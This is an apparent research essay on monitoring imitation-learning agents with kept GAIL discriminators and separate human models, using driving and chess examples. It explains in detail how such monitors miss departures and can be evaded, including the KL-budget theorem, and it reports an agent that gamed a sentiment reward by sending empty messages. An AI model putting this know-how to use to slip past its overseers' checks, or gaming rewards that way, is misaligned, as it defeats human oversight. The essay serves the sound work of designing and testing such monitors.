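Developers normally have no use for the discriminator after training. But they could keep it, compute D for each action the imitator proposes, and block the action or raise an alarm when D passes a threshold. Computing D requires only the proposed action, so the check can run before the car moves.

In the driving example, the imitator reverses at clear junctions with probability 0.01 and humans with probability 0.0001. If both meet clear junctions equally often, 100 of every 101 such reversals come from the imitator, so an ideal discriminator outputs 0.990 for them. It outputs 0.497 for driving on at a clear junction. A threshold of 0.9 would therefore flag all of the roughly 900 reversals the imitator makes at clear junctions in 100,000 situations, whereas the novelty check caught none. The imitator's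 own driving also provides plenty of reversals for training. Ten thousand situations recorded from human drivers contain about one reversal at a clear junction, while 10,000 from the imitator contain about 90.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposes this use in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, where he suggests rejecting any action that the classifier attributes to the imitator. There seems to be no published test of the idea. *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (2022) covers a similar subject, but its discriminator only supplies the training signal. *OIL-AD* (2024) looks for anomalies in sequences of decisions, but its method builds on behavioral cloning. *Sequential Adversarial Anomaly Detection for One-Class Event Data* (2019) trains a detector against a generator, but its "demonstrations" are examples of the anomalies themselves, so the detector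 learns to recognize a known kind of anomaly. A check on an imitator has to notice departures that nobody has collected. Predictions about the strengths and weaknesses of a discriminator kept after training therefore have to rest on the mathematics, on how discriminators behave during training, and on the neighboring field of detecting machine-written text.

### What the discriminator's output measures

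Baram, Anschel and Mannor (2016), in *Model-based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, worked out what an ideal discriminator computes. Let p be the demonstrators' probabilities, as before, and q the imitator's. If half of the training pairs come from each side, Bayes' rule gives

D(s, a) = q(s, a) / (q(s, a) + p(s, a))

Dividing the top and bottom by q(s, a) leaves

D(s, a) = 1 / (1 + p(s, a)/q(s, a))

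Each joint probability has a situation part and an action part, so the ratio splits into two factors:

D(s, a) = 1 / (1 + φ(s, a) × ψ(s))

φ(s, a) = p(a | s) / q(a | s)

ψ(s) = p(s) / q(s)

The *action ratio* φ is how much more often demonstrators take this action in this situation than the imitator does. The *situation ratio* ψ is how much more often they meet the situation at all. (If the training set holds nine imitator pairs for every human one, φψ is divided by nine and every output shifts towards 1, so a builder should either balance the two sides or correct for the imbalance.)

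The split is easier to work with on a logarithmic scale. The *log-odds* of D are ln(D/(1 − D)), which is positive when the pair is more likely to be the imitator's and negative when it is more likely to be a demonstrator's. For an ideal discriminator,

log-odds of D = −ln φ − ln ψ

This equals the joint surprise of the pair under the demonstrators' probabilities minus that under the imitator's. The plain joint score flags every flood. The subtraction avoids this when the imitator meets floods as often as the demonstrators do and handles them the same way, because the two surprises then cancel and D is 0.5. But the score still adds the contributions of the situation and the action, and now these can cancel each other.

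### A bad action that cancels out

Suppose the imitator drives on at 5 percent of pedestrians, where humans do so at 1 percent. Suppose also that it has come to prefer quiet streets, so that it meets pedestrians one fifth as often as the demonstrators did: in 1.98 percent of situations instead of 9.9. For driving on at a pedestrian,

φ = 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2

ψ = 0.099 / 0.0198 = 5

φ × ψ = 1, so D = 0.5

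In 100,000 situations, the imitator and the human demonstrators each keep driving toward a pedestrian 99 times. Because the counts are equal, even an accurate discriminator cannot distinguish the imitator's cases from the humans'. But the imitator meets only a fifth as many pedestrians, so it is five times as likely as a human to drive at any pedestrian it meets.

Lowering the threshold makes things worse. If clear junctions replace the missing pedestrians, they make up 97.92 percent of the imitator's situations, compared with 90 percent of the demonstrators'. The table assumes that the imitator handles clear junctions and floods exactly as people do. The last column gives the output, 1/(1 + φ), of a discriminator that compares only the actions.

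| Situation and action | φ | ψ | D | D from actions alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear junction, drive on | 1 | 0.92 | **0.521** | 0.500 |
| Flood, any action | 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Pedestrian, drive on | 0.2 | 5 | **0.500** | 0.833 |
| Pedestrian, stop | 1.04 | 5 | 0.161 | 0.490 |

The car should drive on at an empty junction, but doing so gets a higher score than driving on when a pedestrian is ahead. A threshold low enough to flag the pedestrian case would stop the car at nearly every junction.

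Some discriminators cannot detect a bad action because the action is not one of their inputs. In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), behavioral cloning matches the demonstrators' actions, and the adversarial part matches only the situations they reach. A discriminator of this kind outputs 1/(1 + ψ) and would give the same score to every action at a clear junction, including reversing. A builder who inherits a discriminator should therefore check what inputs it takes.

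### Removing the situation from the score

The cancellation is avoidable, because ψ depends only on the situation. A builder can train an additional discriminator, D_s, that sees situations without actions. Its ideal output is 1/(1 + ψ) and its log-odds are −ln ψ. Subtracting them leaves the part that comes from the action:

log-odds of D − log-odds of D_s = −ln φ

At the pedestrian, D is 0.5 (log-odds 0) and D_s is 1/6 (log-odds −1.61). The difference in log-odds is 1.61, or ln 5, which means the imitator drives on five times as often as the demonstrators do in that situation.

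Researchers already estimate ratios this way when they train imitators from fixed datasets. *DexDICE* (2026) trains classifiers on situation-action pairs and turns each output into a ratio by dividing it by one minus itself. *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching* (2022) does the same with situations alone. (Its printed formula has a minus sign that does not fit its own definition of the classifier. Signs are easy to get wrong here, and worth trying out on a case with a known answer.)

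The subtraction is sensitive to small errors when the imitator and its demonstrators meet very different situations. If the correct value of D_s is 0.01 and the network outputs 0.02, the log-odds change by 0.70, nearly half of the 1.61 that the check has to detect. Camera images often contain some detail that reveals which side they came from, so both discriminators may output values this extreme. The check then depends on a small difference between two large, uncertain log-odds.

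Alternatively, the builder can make ψ equal to 1 from the start. The imitator proposes an action for each situation in the demonstrations without carrying it out, and a new discriminator learns to tell the proposed actions from the recorded ones. Both sets of actions now come from the same situations, so D is 1/(1 + φ), and driving on at a pedestrian scores 0.833. This method requires no driving, and I expect it to be the more reliable of the two corrections for most builders.

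 However, it only tests situations that the demonstrators met. Anything the imitator does after drifting somewhere else stays out of the comparison.

The nearest precedent is *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* (2021), whose discriminator is also trained on situations the demonstrators encountered, but compares their actions with random ones. With three equally likely random actions, driving on at a pedestrian would score 0.971 and reversing at a clear junction 0.9997, whichever imitator is driving. Such a discriminator in effect estimates how probable the action is for a human, so it cannot detect whether the imitator does something too often.

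A discriminator trained on the imitator's own actions can tell the imitator from its demonstrators if the builder adds up the evidence across encounters. In the pedestrian example, each pass adds 1.61 nats of evidence that the imitator is driving, and each stop subtracts 0.04. If the imitator passes 5 percent of pedestrians, the evidence grows by about 0.041 nats per encounter on average. It reaches odds of 100 to 1 after about 110 pedestrians, provided the encounters are independent and the discriminator's ratios are accurate.

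### An output of 0.5 can mean two things

When GAIL succeeds, the imitator's state-action pairs are distributed like the demonstrators', and an ideal discriminator outputs 0.5 for all of them. A builder who keeps the final discriminator from a successful run can therefore learn almost nothing from its outputs. An output of 0.5 doesn't even confirm a good match, because a weak discriminator also outputs 0.5.

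In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) trained a GAIL imitator to play a robotic version of Klask, a table game in which two players move magnetic pegs to knock a ball into a goal. The imitator played poorly and mostly hovered near the center of the board. To find out what the discriminator had learned, they varied the distance between peg and ball and held everything else fixed. The discriminator's output always favored the demonstrator (a trained program) when the peg was closer to the ball, so it had learned something true about good play. But the output varied only between 0.50 and 0.52 across the whole range of distances.

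The imitator also commanded its maximum speed of 1 meter per second in 99.65 percent of steps, while the demonstrator never exceeded 0.2 meters per second. Sohm and colleagues suggest that the discriminator may have separated the two by speed alone. That is hard to reconcile with its reported accuracy of 55 to 60 percent, since a simple speed rule would have been right almost every time. The discriminator's output gave little sign of a departure that measuring speed would have revealed.

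Part of the reason may be that adversarial training works best with a discriminator that is not too good. To keep training stable, Sohm and colleagues stopped updating theirs whenever its accuracy on the imitator's pairs rose above 75 percent. Christiano also notes that the imitator and discriminator need to stay roughly equal in strength. A monitor doesn't need this balance and should be as strong as the builder can make it.

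### A check the imitator has trained against

Step 3 of GAIL searches for behavior that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrators'. If the discriminator wrongly classifies some of the imitator's behavior this way, training doesn't penalize that behavior and may reward it. The same discriminator is then a poor choice of monitor, because its errors and the imitator's are no longer independent.

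The classifier may also no longer detect earlier faults. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano points out that if a classifier is trained only against the imitator's latest strategy, the two can cycle through strategies indefinitely, with the classifier losing every time. He proposes training it against all the strategies that have appeared so far. This also helps a monitor, because a fault that disappeared early in training could return after a software update.

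A cleaner solution is to train a new discriminator after the imitator is finished, on demonstrations that neither network has used. Its output must never serve as a training signal, even in later rounds of training, or the problem will come back.

### Actions that neither side has taken

The formula for D is undefined when p(s, a) and q(s, a) are both zero. The network still outputs a number for such pairs, but training has not determined it.

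Such gaps are common even in the driving example. If humans and the imitator both reverse at one pedestrian in 10,000, then 10,000 recorded situations from each have an 82 percent chance of containing no such reversal. The discriminator's output for reversing at a pedestrian then depends on how the network extrapolates. It might be close to 1, because reversing at clear junctions is typical of the imitator, or close to 0, because pedestrians are typical of the demonstrators. The same applies to an action like accelerating hard into a flood.

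This matters most for an imitator that changes its behavior after release, as in the argument about a hidden goal-directed subprogram. By assumption, it did not take its new actions during training. Random actions, as used in D2-Imitation, fill part of the gap by giving the discriminator examples of actions that no one takes, but only in situations the demonstrators met. In other situations, the builder also needs a novelty check.

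### When the imitator changes

Builders replace their imitators regularly, and a discriminator fitted to one version may have learned that version's particular faults. Evidence on this comes from programs that detect machine-written text. Language models start out as imitators of human writing, and researchers have tested many classifiers on the output of models that did not exist when they were trained. (Other detectors score how probable a text is under a language model, which is closer to the approach of the next section.)

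*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) trained classifiers on 30 measurable features of a text, such as its punctuation and the variety of its sentence lengths. One classifier learned from a collection called PAN CLEF and another from a larger one called COLING. The test texts came from three newer models:

| Classifier trained on | GPT-5.2 texts missed | DeepSeek V3.2 texts missed | Gemini 3 Pro texts missed |
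|---|---|---|---|
| PAN CLEF | 23.25% | 0.76% | 0.43% |
| COLING | 3.42% | 3.51% | 18.40% |

Each classifier failed on a different model, so a good result on one new model did not guarantee a good result on the next. Even the low miss rates call for caution, because this test contained no human texts, and a classifier can miss very little by flagging almost everything. The COLING classifier did something like this on its own benchmark, where it flagged 2,753 of 3,720 human texts (74 percent).

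Other studies found more transfer between models. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) trained detectors on ChatGPT's answers and tested them on five open models with between 1 and 13 billion parameters. On the same kind of questions as in training, a detector built on RoBERTa had an AUROC between 97.6 and 99.3 percent for all five. On a different kind of question, a detector built on DeBERTa fell to between 49.9 and 60.7 percent, close to guessing, whichever model had written the text. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) also found substantial transfer among several GPT models, but warns that detectors built for older models often struggle with newer ones.

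Together, these studies suggest that a discriminator may well keep working when the imitator is updated to a similar one, but is more likely to fail when the situations change. They don't show whether this holds for cars or robots, where a single action carries far less information than a page of text. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) changes the instructions, the model or the dataset one at a time and measures the accuracy after each change. Applying the same design to driving would mean testing the discriminator on a new imitator in the old city and on the old imitator in a new city before relying on it when both change.

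Combining classifiers may help too. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* trained four kinds of classifier on each of two text collections, PAN CLEF and COLING, and tested them on a third. Pooling the four kinds raised the average F1 score (a measure that reflects both missed texts and false alarms, where 100 is best) from 64.0 to 94.6 for those trained on PAN CLEF and from 78.6 to 87.1 for those trained on COLING.

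### Harmless tells

A discriminator can also fail in the opposite direction and flag everything the imitator does, because it can use any consistent difference between the imitator's data and the demonstrators', whether or not that difference matters. For example, if the demonstrators were recorded with an older camera that captures color differently, a discriminator can reach perfect accuracy using only the color of the sky.

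The COLING text classifier relied most on the number of paragraphs. The machine texts it caught and the human texts it wrongly flagged both had a median of one paragraph, while the human texts it passed had a median of 17. A discriminator could also exploit how the human actions in the Klask recordings were obtained. The players' actions were not logged as commands, so Sohm and colleagues reconstructed them from the peg's movement, which makes each action almost exactly predictable from the positions around it. An imitator's commands would not match the movement as closely, and a discriminator could learn to detect that difference without learning anything about how people play.

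Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, studied the problem with simulated robot arms and 100 human demonstrations per task. In one task the robot had to lift a red block while two other blocks lay nearby. The discriminator reached perfect accuracy by memorizing where the blocks lay at the start of each demonstration. When tested on 25 new human demonstrations, it classified them as the imitator's. As a run-time check, it would have raised false alarms on the human demonstrators.

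The problem gets worse as the imitator improves. Early in training, the discriminator can recognize the imitator most easily by its clumsy movements. Once the imitator moves like a person, only irrelevant differences remain, so the discriminator relies on those. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Saharia and colleagues, 2020) describes a related problem, in which training pushes the discriminator to give low scores to the imitator's episodes even when they succeed at the task, because the labels record only who acted.

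The 2019 paper's remedy, TRAIL, trains the discriminator to ignore irrelevant differences by using the first ten frames of each episode, before the demonstrator or the imitator has done anything that bears on the task. If the discriminator can tell whose frames they are, it must be relying on a difference that is irrelevant to the task. TRAIL checks the discriminator's accuracy on these frames and, whenever it is at least one half, reverses the training objective for them so that the discriminator unlearns that difference. The resulting discriminator gave new human demonstrations scores similar to those of the old ones. With the two extra blocks on the table, imitators trained with TRAIL earned about 180 of a possible 200 points, compared with about 30 for a similar method that didn't use the early frames.

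For a monitor, the 25 held-out demonstrations are as useful as the remedy. If the discriminator flags human recordings that were set aside from training, that is a sign it is relying on something other than the difference between human and imitator behavior. Early frames only expose differences that are visible at the start, so they would miss a slight tremor in the imitator's steering that appears only once the car is moving.

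TRAIL's experiments also come closest to using a discriminator live. During training, the program restarted an episode when the discriminator's score had stayed above the episode's median for ten steps in a row. A high score meant "demonstrator", so the rule ended episodes when the agent looked too human. This kept the discriminator from learning, from successful episodes, more ways to tell the agent from its demonstrators.

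### Meeting halfway

Christiano deals with tells by changing the demonstrations. In his scheme, as in GAIL, Arthur (the imitator) tries to pass for Hugh (a human), and Eva (the classifier) tries to tell them apart. Hugh also tries to pass for Arthur, but he must always complete the task. This lets Hugh remove the differences that Arthur cannot.

He illustrates this with a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star and the imitator cannot learn to do so. Eva may learn that whoever collects a star is human. The imitator then keeps trying to collect stars and scores badly, even if it could have matched the human's score in other ways. In Christiano's scheme, the human inspects what Eva has learned and stops collecting stars. Eva trains again, and the process repeats until the human cannot remove any of the remaining differences without failing at the task.

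This would make a run-time alarm more informative, because Eva could no longer rely on stars. Christiano also describes how the check could continue after release. Most of the time, the imitator's action goes ahead. Occasionally, at random or when another system suspects an error, everything pauses and the human chooses an action without seeing the imitator's. Eva then guesses which action is the human's. Such a pause is practical for a program that writes documents, but not for a car approaching a crossing.

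The scheme has drawbacks. Hugh has to understand Eva well enough to know how she distinguishes him from Arthur, which is difficult if Eva is a large neural network. Existing recordings cannot be changed, so a company with years of driving logs would have to collect new ones. Some tasks may also have no method that both Hugh and Arthur can use. In Christiano's example, if Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, they share no way of moving, although each can move well in his own way.

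A tell may also be a difference that matters. Suppose that human drivers slow down slightly whenever a child stands near the kerb, and the imitator cannot learn to do so. Eva would detect this, and drivers who wanted to pass for the imitator would have to stop slowing down. Christiano's condition that Hugh always completes the task prevents this only if the task's definition includes slowing down for children.

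## Scoring each action under a separate model of the demonstrators

A discriminator learns from the imitator's driving as well as from people's, so a new version of the imitator may call for a new discriminator. A *human model* leaves the imitator out. It estimates, from demonstrations alone, the probability that a demonstrator would take action a in situation s, and the check computes the surprise of whatever action the imitator proposes. The builder takes three steps:

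1. Train the human model on recorded situations and actions, with the same loss as in behavioral cloning, and preferably on recordings that the imitator has not used.
2. Keep the human model out of the imitator's training, as with a discriminator meant for monitoring, and don't use its scores to pick the best of several imitators.
3. At run time, compute −ln h(a | s) for each proposed action, where h(a | s) is the human model's probability, and raise an alarm if the result passes a threshold.

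The check needs a separate human model, even though step 1 is also how one trains an imitator, because the imitator's own probabilities contain the fault that the check is meant to find. If the imitator reverses at one clear junction in a hundred, reversing scores 4.61 nats under its own probabilities and 9.21 under the human model's. If the imitator gets worse and reverses half the time, its own score for reversing falls to 0.69, while the human model's score stays at 9.21.

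With the exact frequencies of the driving example and a threshold of 4 nats, the check flags all of the roughly 900 reversals in 100,000 situations and none of the floods. A perfect copy of the demonstrators would raise about 109 alarms in the same number of situations. In 99 of these, it would keep driving toward a pedestrian, as one person in a hundred does, and few builders would object to an alarm for that. Detecting an imitator that does this far too often still requires counting over many actions.

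### A strong move in an ordinary chess position

Nobody knows the exact frequencies for real drivers. The best-studied models of human behavior come from chess, where websites have recorded hundreds of millions of games along with each player's rating and remaining time. Chess also provides a clear example of a non-human action in a familiar situation. Suppose a beginner in a common position plays a quiet move whose point becomes clear only ten moves later. The move is odd only because a beginner played it. Since the position is ordinary and the move is excellent, neither a novelty check nor a check for mistakes would flag it.

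*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, a family of models trained to predict the chess moves people make. Maia uses the type of neural network that strong engines use to choose winning moves. Each of its nine versions learned from 12 million games between players in one 100-point rating band, from 1100 to 1900. The games came from the website Lichess, where the average rating was 1525. Stockfish, a leading engine, chose the same move as the human player in 33 to 41 percent of test positions, and the best version of Leela, another engine, did so in 46 percent. The Maia versions reached about 51 to 53 percent, each doing best on players rated close to those it had learned from.

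Weakening the engines did not make them better models of weak players. Stockfish generally predicted even 1100-rated players better when it searched more deeply. An engine set to lose as often as a beginner still makes different mistakes from the beginner's, so a builder needs a model trained on people rather than a weakened engine.

The same tests indicate how many engine moves a human model could flag. Stockfish at its strongest tested setting agreed with Maia's first choice in 42 to 46 percent of positions, depending on the Maia version. These moves get low scores because Maia rates them as the most likely for a person. Some of the remaining moves will also be common human choices. A single engine move is often not a departure from human play, so a player who uses only a few engine moves per game is hard to catch.

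*How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) proposes human models as a baseline for catching cheats, who would stand out by deviating from people in general or from their own past play. Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, point out that a player can consult an engine only in hard positions and still match an honest player's total number of engine-like moves. A conditional score from a human model should help catch such cheats. Few people find the engine's move in a hard position, so the move scores high there even if the player's totals look normal. Turk and Polson's own detector instead looks for accuracy that rises just after positions become hard. In a test on simulated players, it caught 98 percent of the blatant cheats but almost none of the subtle ones.

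### How often human models match people

Models of human chess play have improved noticeably since 2020. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with a single one that takes both players' ratings as inputs. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presented Maia-3, which treats each of the 64 squares as a separate input and also uses the seven previous positions. Two other recent models, one from *Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) and one from *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026), add the clock as an input.

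| Human model | Matches the human move | Test positions |
|---|---|---|
| Maia (closest version) | 51.6% | Blitz games, without time trouble |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | The same |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% | The same |
| Otter | 55.23% | Rapid games |
| Maia-3 | 55.45% | Bullet, blitz and rapid games, with time trouble |
| Dziwniel and Lu's model | 56.79% | The same |

Figures are comparable only if they come from the same test positions. A match rate of 57 percent is better than it may sound, since a player has more than 30 legal moves on average. Two people of equal strength often choose different moves, so even a perfect model of human play would fall well short of 100 percent.

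The match rate is a poor test of a model for a run-time check, though, because it depends only on which move the model gives the highest probability, while an alarm depends on the moves with the lowest probabilities. If the model gives a move a probability of 1 in 10,000, people should play such moves about once in 10,000 times. A model could have an excellent match rate and still get these low probabilities wrong by a factor of a hundred, which would shift its scores for those moves by 4.6 nats.

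*Perplexity* comes closer because it is the exponential of the average surprise, which includes the unlikely moves. Tang and colleagues report an average perplexity of 4.07 for Maia-2, down from 4.67. They give the unit as bits, but perplexity in the usual sense has no unit. If 4.07 is a perplexity in that sense, human moves score about 1.40 nats on average. Human actions in the driving example average only 0.19, so each task needs its own threshold.

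### Conditioning on skill and the clock

The beginner's excellent move is suspicious only if the human model takes the player's skill into account. Suppose experts play it 90 percent of the time and beginners 2 percent. The move has a probability of 0.46 under a model fitted to an equal mix of both, which gives it a score of 0.78 nats. It scores 3.91 nats under a model of beginners.

The effect can be just as large in real positions. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at the lowest ratings and the best move at higher ones. Maia-2's first choice in these positions was the best move 14.4 percent of the time for ratings below 1200 and 89.4 percent for ratings from 1800 to 1999. Jiao and colleagues selected the positions for this contrast, so the figures show how far the rating can move the prediction,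 not how often it does.

A single network that covers all ratings also gives more consistent predictions from one rating to the next. With nine separate networks, the predicted chance of a good move can rise at one rating, drop at the next and rise again. Tang and colleagues found that the probability of the correct move rose steadily with rating in only 1 percent of a random sample of positions under the original Maia models, compared with 27 percent under Maia-2. A check built on the older models could therefore flag a move by a player rated 1399 and pass the same move by a player rated 1400. The current engine can target any rating from 600 to 2600, according to the project's website, Maia Chess. A builder still has to choose a rating, and so specify whom the imitator should copy.

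Jiao and colleagues also examined why Maia-2 plays worse at low ratings. They trained simple classifiers to read 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from the network's internal state. The classifiers averaged about 96 percent accuracy, which barely changed with the rating. The network therefore still represents threats that its predictions at low ratings don't take into account. Retraining only its last layer, 8.2 percent of the parameters, raised the share of best moves at the lowest ratings from 14.4 to 82.8 percent. So a small change can make an imitator of weak players play strongly, and a departure could take that form. The human model has the same weakness, which is a good reason to freeze its parameters and verify the rating it receives.

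People also play worse under time pressure. Dziwniel and Lu found that human moves were on average 60 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) worse than the engine's best move when players had more than half their time left, and 136 centipawns worse when they had less than 5 percent. They then trained two versions of the same network, one with access to the clock and one without. In positions of severe time trouble, people blundered 11.6 percent of the time, the version with the clock 11.4 percent, and the version without it 9.5 percent. When Dziwniel and Lu changed the first version's clock input to show plenty of time on the same boards, its rate dropped to 9.0 percent, so the difference came from the clock and not from the positions.

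A check that ignores the clock therefore assigns too much surprise to a hurried human's blunders and too little to a perfect move that an engine plays with two seconds left. The time taken is also part of the action, and a builder can score it too. People in severe time trouble moved after 1.2 seconds on average. The network with the clock predicted 1.3 seconds, and the one without it predicted 3.1. An imitator that timed its moves by the 3.1-second estimate would be easy to recognize, even if the moves themselves were perfectly human.

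Earlier moves also improve predictions. Kumar S found that adding the last 20 moves raised Otter's match rate by 5.24 percentage points, and adding the clock raised it by another 2.38. But history has a drawback for a monitor, because the recent actions at run time are the imitator's own. After several odd actions, the human model may give the next odd one a higher probability.

### Low scores in unfamiliar situations

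A human model can only report what its data support. The simplest way to estimate probabilities from counts without ever getting zero is *add-one smoothing*, which adds one imaginary case of each action to the real ones. With three possible actions,

h(a | s) = (times demonstrators took a in s + 1) / (times they met s + 3)

Suppose a company records 9,000 clear junctions and no demonstrator reverses at any of them. Reversing then has a probability of 1/9,003 and scores 9.1 nats. Suppose also that the company recorded only in the dry season and has no floods. Every action at a flood then has a probability of 1/3 and scores 1.1 nats, well below the threshold of 4. The score of an action that no demonstrator took depends only on how often they met the situation:

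| Recorded cases of the situation | Score of an action nobody took |
|---|---|
| 9,000 | 9.1 |
| 52 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 2.6 |
| 0 | 1.1 |

The check flags an action that none of the demonstrators took only once there are 52 recorded cases of the situation. Floods make up one situation in a thousand, so the company would need about 52,000 recordings to include 52 floods. With fewer cases, the check passes every action.

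A score of 1.1 nats in a flood reflects the model's lack of information about what the demonstrators would do there, and is not evidence that they would take the action. A builder can avoid misreading it by also computing a novelty score and relying on the action score only where novelty is low.

Neural networks do not count cases, so they need not become uniformly uncertain on unfamiliar inputs. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) used Maia as one member of a team, where it could face positions unlike those in its training data, and examined whether it still played like a person. Maia favored captures and checks over subtler moves, as people do, but it was no more reluctant than Leela to move pieces backwards. The result is encouraging about Maia's general style, but it doesn't establish that Maia's probabilities for very unlikely moves remain accurate in such positions, and an alarm depends on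 those probabilities.

### A small distance that permits a large departure

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* turns this weakness into a theorem about reward-seeking agents that have to stay close to a human model. Cohen and colleagues measure closeness by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For a policy π and a human model h,

KL(π ‖ h) = average of [ln π(a | s) − ln h(a | s)] over the actions that π takes

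The KL divergence of π from the human model is the average surprise of π's actions under the human model, minus their average surprise under π itself. A policy with a small divergence therefore produces few alarms beyond those its own randomness would cause.

KL divergence also depends on the order of its two arguments and does not obey the *triangle inequality*, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Even if π and the demonstrators are both close to h, π can be infinitely far from the demonstrators. Suppose that the demonstrators never reverse at a clear junction and that the human model gives reversing a probability of 0.01, with everything else in the right proportion. The demonstrators' divergence from the model is then −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, so the model is nearly perfect by the usual training measure. An imitator that matches the model exactly has zero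 divergence from it, but its divergence from the demonstrators is infinite, because it reverses at one clear junction in a hundred and they never do. Training a human model reduces only the demonstrators' divergence from the model.

Limiting *total variation*, which is based on plain differences in probability, can be worse than limiting KL divergence. Raising an action's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 is a difference of less than 0.01, but it lowers the action's surprise by 4.6 nats. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent under a total-variation limit raises the probability of reward-maximizing actions only, even if the human model is perfect. Under a KL limit, an action that has zero probability under the human model at least stays impossible.

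### The theorem on unprecedented events

The main theorem concerns an idealized human model that averages the predictions of every possible computer program. Each program starts with a weight of 2^(-n), where n is its length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. Programs that predict the data well then gain weight. Add-one smoothing is a simpler average of this kind, taken over all possible sets of three probabilities, each equally likely at the start. Trusted people choose the first actions in the record. Then an event E occurs for the first time.

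The theorem states that some policy earns nearly the maximum reward from then on, while its total KL divergence from the human model stays below a limit. The limit depends on how simple the event and the reward are to describe. It does not depend on how safely the people behaved. The proof constructs the policy's alibi as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts the people's actions.
2. Add an instruction: once E has happened, predict the actions of a policy that earns high reward.
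3. The addition takes Δ bits of code, to describe E, the reward, and a search for such a policy. The longer program therefore starts with a weight 2^−Δ times that of the original.
4. Until E happens, both programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio of their weights.
5. When E happens, at least a share 2^−Δ of the human model's total weight predicts the high-reward policy, and following that policy costs at most Δ bits of KL divergence.

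The limit covers the whole remaining run. If Δ were 20 bits, the total would be at most 13.9 nats, or an average of 0.014 per action over 1,000 actions. A per-action check with a threshold of 4 nats would catch the switch if most of the total fell on one action, but might miss it if ten actions shared the total equally, since each would add only about 1.4 nats.

More demonstrations help very little. As they cover more simple events, the simplest event that has not yet occurred gradually becomes more complex. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to the experience of self-driving car companies, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

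The theorem may not fully apply to a real monitor, because no computer can run the idealized model and a neural network may rule out simple behavior that the ideal model would allow. The theorem also shows only that a harmful policy exists within the limit, assuming that near-maximal reward is harmful, and not that a system will find it. Training for reward favors such a policy in a way that training only to copy people does not, so the theorem bears most directly on systems that start as imitators and then receive reward training under a KL penalty. The model used in that penalty is a poor monitor for these systems because it was already used to train them.

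### A language model that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. The agent wrote the teacher's side of a conversation and Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, a separate program rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 *tokens* (words or pieces of words). Mixtral also served as the human model, and the design of the agent's network limited its total KL divergence from this model to 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

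With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty messages. An empty message from the teacher tended to produce an empty one from the student, which the program rated as neutral and rewarded with 0.5. The agent also stopped putting blank lines between messages, because shorter exchanges left room for more of them. With 10 nats, it used most of its budget trying to produce empty exchanges but couldn't do so reliably.

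Most of the divergence came from the first few replies. Once the transcript contained several silent turns, Mixtral also predicted more silence, so staying silent added very little divergence. Because of this dependence on history, a check that scored each token in context would have most of its evidence at the start of the conversation and little later on, even though the strange behavior continued. Making conversations longer without raising the total budget lowered the average divergence per token, but the share of empty messages stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with a budget of 20. The average divergence per action can therefore fall without the behavior improving.

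GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the untrained Mixtral's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 88.7 percent of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent's in 84.7 percent. It preferred the 10-nat agent's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 82.3 percent.

A budget of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations would have a teacher who repeatedly didn't respond to a student's remarks. If they are right, the agent was farther from real teachers than from the model of them. They did not measure this, which would be hard without a very large collection of conversations. The experiment also differs from the theorem in that silence happened to be both simple and well rewarded, rather than simple *because* it was well rewarded. The numbers come from seven training runs, one of which the researchers discarded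 because the agent had learned too little.

### Overconfidence away from the data

Real human models can also fail in the opposite way. Many models of continuous actions, such as steering angles, output a mean m and a standard deviation σ for a bell-shaped distribution. The surprise of an action a is then

(a − m)² / (2σ²) + ln(σ√(2π))

The score uses a probability density, so it depends on the unit of measurement and can be negative. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2021) showed in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* that the predicted spread can collapse in situations far from the demonstrations, where it ought to grow. Suppose a sensible driver at a flood might steer 5 degrees from the model's mean. With a predicted spread of σ = 5 degrees, this action scores 3.0 nats. If σ has collapsed to 0.5 degrees, it scores 50.2 nats. The check then flags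 nearly every action that isn't close to the mean, even though the mean is itself little better than a guess.

Models of discrete actions can also be overconfident. If a network treats a flooded road like a clear junction, it gives reversing a probability of 0.0001, and therefore a score of 9.2 nats, although one human driver in five would reverse. Continuing into the water scores only 0.05 nats. This model therefore flags a common human response to a flood, whereas the smoothed model passes every action there.

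Rudner and colleagues replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predicted spread grows with distance from the data. This fixes the overconfidence, but a wide spread lets more actions pass, as it did with the smoothed model. A builder can find out which fault a network has by leaving one kind of situation out of its training, then scoring both ordinary and absurd actions in that situation.

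### Errors that the human model and the imitator share

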